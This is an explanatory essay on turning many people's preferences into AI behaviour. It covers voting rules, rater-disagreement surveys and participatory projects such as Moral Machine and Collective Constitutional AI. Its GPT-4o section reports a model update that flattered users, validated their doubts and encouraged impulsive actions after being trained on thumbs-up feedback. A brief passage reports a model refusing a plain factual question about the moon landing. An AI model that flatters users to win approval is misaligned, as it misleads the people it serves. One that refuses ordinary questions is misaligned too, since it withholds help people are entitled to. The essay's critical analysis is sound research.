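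In this example, the 20 right-wing raters affect P's result as much as the 80 left-wing ones, because the two sides count equally whatever their size. The same approach would favour B in the medicine example if raters marked their first two choices as helpful. Both groups would then support B, while only the sixty would support A, and A would still lose if the sixty were ninety. Giving each side equal weight is a value judgement that the data can't show to be right. The method also corrects only for the disagreement that the viewpoint scale captures. If both sides believe the same false claim, a note that repeats it can still score well.

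According to its documentation, Community Notes gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful, and filters ratings on this basis. But in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. Their alternative is meant to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

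Requiring agreement can delay accurate notes or keep them from appearing. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, reports that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often never appeared. When a helpful note did appear, the median delay after the misleading post was more than 15 hours, although posts get most of their views in the first few hours. ISD says notes do reduce engagement with misleading content. But if a post has already received 80% of the views it would otherwise get, a note that halves the remaining views reduces the total by only 10%.

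A note's effect on views is hard to measure because interest in most posts fades anyway, so comparing views before and after the note would exaggerate its influence. Researchers can instead combine posts without notes into a "synthetic control" whose views matched those of the noted post until the note appeared. The gap in views afterwards is an estimate of the note's effect. This works only if nothing else, such as a news report debunking the claim, affected views at the same time.

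X could show more notes sooner by lowering the threshold, but it would then publish more notes that one side regards as partisan. ISD warns that this could erode the trust that makes the notes effective. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly requires people who have disagreed about earlier notes to agree that a note is helpful, so it may face the same trade-off.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

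OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably made the flattery worse.

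A small change in weights can cause this. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid response wins by 0.68 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering one wins by 0.69 to 0.67. Strong training can turn even that small lead into a large change in behaviour.

The thumbs data were one of several possible causes. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI describes no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't show how much that signal contributed. Even so, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

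Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, though none specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

### Why people choose responses that are bad for them

The users' approval was weak evidence because, like the training signal, it recorded only what people liked at the time. If people enjoy flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well in a test of whether they like it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

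This is another case of the inversion problem, in which behaviour reflects people's circumstances as well as what they want. Stanford's textbook gives the example of doctors prescribing differently over the day as they get tired. A system that learned from their decisions would learn the effects of fatigue as if they were medical judgment.

A response that raters choose can be bad in several ways. A rater may miss a false claim, and would change their mind if someone pointed it out. They may enjoy a response that praises their business plan, then regret choosing it after losing their savings. Or they may knowingly want something that harms someone else. Better information would help with the first problem and later feedback with the second, but the third is a conflict between people's interests.

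Neither more votes nor a different voting rule would have solved OpenAI's problem. Suppose 70 out of 100 users prefer the flattering response when they read it, but only 30 would still prefer it a month later. Immediate votes measure only the initial preference, so collecting more of them or combining them differently wouldn't show the later drop.

Stanford suggests asking raters how confident they are, letting them discuss the options before they answer, and modelling influences such as fatigue. Researchers could also ask people again later, although that is slow and many may not reply. OpenAI has added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. This commitment would probably have stopped the April update, but it also lets a few employees overrule what users say they like. In *Sycophancy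 in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledges that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

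## Surveys of how far people disagree

The choice of aggregation rule matters most when many people disagree persistently. Several surveys have measured how often people disagree about chatbot responses, but very few have asked anyone the same question twice.

### Whose ratings decide the ranking

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They aimed to match the British and American samples to each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. The other participants came from 33 smaller national samples.

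The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations.

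The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

Some of these shifts may be chance, because the top ten models were nearly tied in random samples of only 100 people. People in different regions also ask about different things, so a model could rank higher in one region because it handles the local topics well. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

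Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the American data, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that served the whole population less well than the models mixed groups chose. Groups of 100 white people chose models that served the population better on average but served people who weren't white worse.

The most popular model in the American sample got the top rating in its set of responses only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But the figure could be just as low if all the raters had identical tastes, because a model may write the best response to one prompt and a poor one to the next. Differences in taste can't easily be separated from this variation in PRISM, since people wrote their own prompts. The best evidence of real disagreement comes from prompts that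 happened to be nearly the same, such as those from seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed within such groups of prompts.

### Responses that vary less than people do

Raters can express a preference only between the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested whether language models offer enough variety. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses to express contrasting values or a balance between them, and the fourth was a standard response from a Llama model.

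Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on self-expression. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but many people leaned towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the people had scores within the models' range.

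The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Each person saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, so part of the spread in people's scores is chance. Even if everyone had clicked at random, about a quarter would have scored below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores varied less because they were averages over all the prompts.

A second result doesn't depend on people's scores. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt independently, as is usual, the set contained a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. In the medicine example, if the starting model never wrote the answer with a warning, no number of comparisons would reveal that forty raters wanted it most.

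Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then fine-tuned models towards each of the four values. The results were close to chance with ordinary candidate responses, but with the varied ones the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and also judged the results, so this experiment shows what a model can learn from varied candidates but not how real people would have chosen.

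The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

But candidate responses written to differ from one another aren't the independent draws that the Borda theorem and the welfare guarantees for RLHF assume. They also make disagreement more likely, so the disagreement rate in Community Alignment won't match the rate for an ordinary chatbot's responses.

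### Style, unclear requests and values

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree. They used two existing datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and published the individual judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response on a scale of 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs.

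The researchers counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters preferred different ones, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several.

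| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One unclear request was to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database server). In one response, the assistant introduced itself as a server, and in the other, it began behaving like one. Disputes over safety refusals come closest to a conflict of moral values. How often they occur depends heavily on which prompts the dataset contains, and MultiPref includes some from a collection about harmful behaviour.

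Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. If someone clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short response, the disagreement would look like a dispute about length. Three of the researchers also agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

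The paper has better evidence that reward models fail to detect disagreement. A useful reward model should give two responses similar scores when raters are divided over them. When ordinary reward models scored one pair that strongly divided raters and one on which they agreed, the score gaps identified the divisive pair 40–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predict a range of scores did so 58–65% of the time with the best training methods, and predicted individual choices about as accurately as ordinary reward models. A language model acting as a judge also failed to detect disagreement. On MultiPref, it declared a winner for 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

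### Asking the same person again

Other researchers have asked the same people the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled. In the larger of two experiments, 52 of the 82 recruits answered enough questions to be included.

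On three easy cases, almost everyone chose the same patient every time. On three controversial ones, people departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six cases. People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain these changes.

These results let us compare how much people disagree with each other and how much one person disagrees with themselves. The last two columns below are calculated from the published splits and from the average and spread of people's consistency.

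| Controversial case | Split of all answers | Two random people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–37 | 53% | 80% |
| Second | 53–47 | 50% | 81% |
| Third | 72–28 | 60% | 83% |

In the second case, two people disagreed about 50% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer about 19% of the time. Across the three cases, roughly two fifths of the disagreement between people came from people changing their own answers, and the rest was difference that lasted for at least the two weeks of the study.

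Boerstler and colleagues themselves report a smaller contrast. They fitted statistical models to people's choices and found 80% agreement between models of the same person in different sessions, compared with 73% between models of different people. But they fitted each session's model to at most 60 choices and each person's overall model to hundreds, so the session models contain more error. Even when they simulated someone who followed fixed rules perfectly, the session models agreed only 89% of the time.

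Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the study with more people and found similar instability. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on harder cases. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Those who dropped out or failed attention checks may well have been less consistent, so instability in the full group was probably higher.

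Comparing two chatbot responses is quite different from choosing between patients described by a short list of facts, and there is much less evidence about it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports retesting ten people after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where their original preference had been slight.

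If people are that inconsistent overall, two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time, which is below the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors on a different task. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people, but it makes me doubt Zhang, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement over ordinary responses reflects settled preferences.

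Instability can also change the majority's verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reanalysed PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since the excluded raters may also have had different values, and removing people can tip a close vote by chance.

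### Noise, ambiguity and real difference

None of these studies can fully separate noise, ambiguity and real difference. The table shows how far each one gets.

| Study | Several people judge the same item | Same person answers again | What the study can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Rarely | No | Average differences between groups |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Yes | No | Little beyond the total disagreement on an item |
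| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Unclear requests, about a fifth of diverging pairs, from other apparent causes |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Instability, about two fifths of disagreement on hard cases, from lasting difference |
| Keswani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Instability, 6–20% of answers, from lasting difference |

Repeating a question doesn't detect every kind of ambiguity. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Both may answer consistently for weeks, so researchers relying on a retest would count their disagreement as a lasting difference in values, even though clearer instructions might remove it. The written explanations in Community Alignment could help researchers find such cases. Unlike a voting rule, a chatbot can ask what the user meant when a request is unclear.

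Even when people continue to disagree, different aggregation rules may choose the same response. Measuring how often Borda's rule and majority voting choose different ones requires many people to rank the same three or more responses. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment directly provides this measurement. PRISM has ratings of up to four responses, but usually from only one person per prompt. Community Alignment has many people per prompt for part of its data, but records only each person's favourite response.

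### What the surveys miss

PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. YouGov's samples were representative but covered only five countries. The kidney studies asked members of the public, who had no stake in the decision. Doctors or patients might be more consistent, or might disagree about different things. A survey of chatbot users also leaves out people who never use a chatbot but can be affected by what it tells others.

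A survey also tends to record first reactions. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. Those people may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

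Strength of feeling is even harder to measure. PRISM's slider partly records it, but has the same calibration problem as all ratings. Consistency is another clue. In both kidney studies, people changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This fits the welfare guarantees' assumption that people make more mistakes when they care less. The guarantees also assume that everyone is equally prone to mistakes, which is harder to check. On the controversial cases, some people gave their usual answer every time and others only about half the time, and we can't tell from the data whether the second group cared less or were just less consistent.

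## Projects that learned decision rules from the people concerned

In most of these surveys, people's answers had no consequences. Some researchers have turned such answers into rules for deciding whom a self-driving car should spare, which charity gets a food donation, which patient gets a kidney and how a chatbot should behave. They showed that this is technically possible, but it is less clear whether the people affected should accept the results.

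### A vote on whom a car should spare

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, killing a different group in each case, and visitors pick the outcome they prefer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices by 1,303,778 people to build a system that could decide such cases itself.

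They fitted a Thurstone model to each person's choices. An outcome's utility was a weighted sum of 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 types of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The average person had made only 14 choices. Many different sets of 23 weights can fit so few choices perfectly, so the individual models can't be very accurate.

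Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of 1.3 million people's models into one model in advance, because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run them all. In an emergency, the car would calculate each outcome's utility under the averaged model and pick the outcome that scores highest.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proves that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once people's individual models have been averaged into one. The averaged model gives each possible ranking of the options a probability, which can be treated as the share of voters who hold that ranking. The option with the highest utility then wins or ties for first under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. These rules include Borda, Copeland, maximin, Bucklin and counting first places.

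To see why, suppose a has a higher utility than b. Any ranking with a above b is then at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. Now suppose a rule picks b and not a. If we move the extra probability from the rankings with a above b to their swapped versions, this only raises b and lowers a, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a rule that treats options alike would have to pick a, which is a contradiction.

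The theorem applies to the averaged model, not to the voters. In the medicine example, Borda's rule picks the answer with a warning (B), while counting first places picks the bare answer (A). But if the sixty hardly mind the warning, B has the highest average utility, so it wins under every rule the theorem covers when utilities are averaged before the vote.

This mattered little on the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with Borda's rule applied to rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but it doesn't test whether the individual models describe people correctly. In simulations with 20 voters and ten features, where the true preferences were known, models fitted to 30 choices per voter led to the right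 winner 84% of the time, and 75% with 20 features.

### Objections to the Moral Machine vote

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the Moral Machine experiment was supposed to describe people's preferences, but some of the same researchers then proposed using the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. But someone playing with a website may answer differently from someone who thinks their answer will govern real cars.

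*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a decision can be "credible", as Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's choices, without being ethical. Leaving out race to keep the system from learning prejudice is an ethical choice, and the result no longer describes the public's values accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues did include gender and profession. They concede that this may be contentious and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm.

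Their main reply is that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. They would use the vote only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it. Designers could add ethical principles later and keep the vote for cases the principles leave open. These restrictions limit how often the vote would matter, but they don't show that popular opinion should decide who dies.

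They expect much of the noise from poorly informed or hasty users to cancel out. That is reasonable for independent mistakes, but averaging can't remove a prejudice that most users share. They describe the system as a proof of concept and tested it only on simulated and recorded data.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and takes it to organisations such as food pantries. Somebody has to decide which of several hundred organisations gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to design an algorithm for recommending recipients. About two dozen took part, including food donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff.

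Each participant built a model of their own views, partly by comparing pairs of possible recipients. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients, and Borda's rule combines the rankings. Unlike the Moral Machine system, this one keeps the individual models separate until the decision.

Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry in a wealthy area, a distant one in a poor area, or a third that is in between on both counts. Two models give priority to distance and rank them nearby, middle, distant. Two others give priority to need and rank them distant, middle, nearby. A fifth ranks them middle, distant, nearby. With 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, the middle pantry wins with 6 points, against 5 for the distant one and 4 for the nearby one, although only one model ranks it first.

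The participants put far more work into their answers than most Moral Machine users did. Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted choices with about 90% accuracy. They also consider the participants well informed and exceptionally thoughtful.

Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part made them more aware of how algorithms work. The researchers conclude that the process made the procedure fairer, improved how the algorithm distributed donations, and helped reveal inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions. A manager could use the findings about inconsistencies even if the algorithm never made a decision, so that benefit doesn't depend on the voting rule. Participants' confidence is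 weaker evidence, since people may feel attached to a model they spent hours building.

The work also influenced practical software. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* says its partnership with Lee and another researcher identified the main factors in choosing a recipient: opening times, storage and the kinds of food accepted, distance, and equity. Equity covers how long an organisation has gone without a donation and how many people nearby lack reliable access to food. The platform already had all of this information except food insecurity statistics. Its use of these factors does not mean that it lets the participants' models vote on each donation.

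### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not with both. Either swap gives two people a kidney, so an algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants ranks them equally.

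In the American national kidney exchange, a committee sets the priorities. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn them from the public. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which characteristics should and shouldn't count. Eighty named age as one that should, 53 named health behaviours such as diet and drinking, and 44 named other aspects of health. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the number who named it. Having dependents came next, with 18, and the researchers used only the top three.

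They then described eight imaginary patients and asked 289 other workers to choose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs. They fitted a single Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers and used its scores as the weights. Since everyone compared every pair, these weights rank the patients in the same order as the Borda count.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Weight |
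|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
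| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match that day. It then looks for the set of that many matches with the highest total weight. It therefore never reduces the number of matches that day to favour a preferred patient.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the weights. The rate was about the same for every type of patient without the weights, but with them the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps that priorities made little difference.

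Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the weights because they come from how often people choose a patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean saving the young one is worth nine times as much. This could matter when the choice is between groups. Under the weights in the table, matching one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type scores 1.003, while matching two of the second type scores 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. These reverse the comparison, by 1.998 to 1.993, but the simulated results hardly changed. The weights' large effect on the results therefore came almost entirely from the order in which they ranked patients.

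Applying a single priority order still overrules everyone who disagrees with it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same survey to estimate how widely people's priorities vary. Whenever a new pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a random set of priorities from this range and used it to rank possible recipients for that pair's donor. Under the priorities drawn for their donor, recipients had an average rank of 3.24 out of eight, where 1 is best. The average was 3.66 when the algorithm used the single set of weights and 4.06 when it used no priorities.

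This improvement is almost guaranteed, because the random method is designed to do well on the same rankings that the test uses. The method resembles a random dictatorship in which each donation follows one simulated person's values. It gives unusual views some influence, but two identical patients may have different chances because the algorithm happened to draw different priorities. Whether that is fairer than a fixed order is a question of values.

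Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers involved, and patient descriptions with more detail than two possible ages. Another problem is that people often change their answers to hard kidney cases when asked again.

### Principles for a chatbot

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic to let members of the public write principles for a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

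Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as keeping up with current events, 275 statements remained.

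The software divided participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The table shows this calculation for two invented statements, assuming the larger group is exactly twice the size of the smaller.

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All who agree | Score |
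|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 |
| Statement Y | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |

Y scores higher although X has more supporters. Like Community Notes, this method rewards agreement across groups. A smaller group can keep out a statement that most people support, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. However, a minority too small or scattered to form its own group in the software can't keep statements out this way.

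The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose this number because Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95, and their training methods were more likely to work on a constitution of similar length. The level of agreement required for inclusion therefore depended on a technical convenience. The cut-off was 0.723, so Y would have been included and X left out. More than half of the statements fell below it.

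The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, a language model uses the instructions to compare two responses, and its choices replace human comparisons. But the participants had voted on each statement separately, so they never said what should happen when statements conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model.

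About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the other in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

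Raters also compared the models for harmlessness. The scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model won about 53% of the time, and the difference was only just statistically significant. The text treats the higher score, which went to the standard model, as better, but the results table labels the score "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model the raters thought was safer.

The public model was more willing to answer some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. On a test based on opinion polls, the public model's answers matched those of every American political group less closely than the standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give political opinions more often. A constitution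 that asks for impartiality can therefore reflect what people want from a chatbot while making the chatbot's answers less like their own.

These comparisons show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they don't show how well the model follows any particular principle, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, also identifies this as an open problem. With only one public constitution, we can't tell whether another thousand Americans would have produced the same changes. The researchers built the public model for this comparison, while the standard constitution was the one Anthropic used for its Claude models.

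### Whether people should accept the result

All of these projects produced a working system, and none needed unusual technology. Giving people real control was harder. Researchers chose which features of an accident to record, how many characteristics of a patient to use and where to draw the line between accepted and rejected principles. Huang and colleagues argue that people may accept a result they disagree with if the process is fair, and that everyone in their process had an equal chance to speak and vote. But participants didn't have an equal say in the choices the researchers made.

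Who participates matters just as much. Food donors and pantries are affected by the algorithm they helped design, unlike survey workers who choose between imaginary kidney patients. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters with methods developed for citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives.

It also matters whether anyone acts on the answers. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values, and says that people tend to trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses data. It also warns that people can tire of repeated consultations that bring no visible results. Organisers could reduce this risk by saying in advance which decisions the vote will settle. Publishing the principles also helps. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate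 a written constitution more easily than thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

The projects can't tell us which aggregation rule is best, because each researcher judged the results differently.

| Project | Rule | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Average of everyone's weights | Agreement with Borda's rule |
| Lee and colleagues | Borda's rule | Participants' views and the distribution of donations |
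| Freedman and colleagues | One set of weights from pooled comparisons | Share of each type of patient matched |
| Freedman | Priorities drawn at random | Recipients' rank under the drawn priorities |
| Huang and colleagues | Product of two groups' agreement rates | Ability, bias, helpfulness and harmlessness |

The projects differed in their participants, questions and amount of data, as well as in the rule they used. If food donors were happier with their system than Moral Machine users would have been with theirs, the reason could be Borda's rule, the hundred comparisons each participant made, or that food is a less painful subject. The two kidney studies come closest to a fair comparison because they used the same survey, but the test favoured the newer method.

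A better test would apply several rules to one group's answers and find the cases where the rules lead to different decisions. Researchers could then show participants those cases, without naming the rules, and ask which decisions they would accept even if they had wanted something else.
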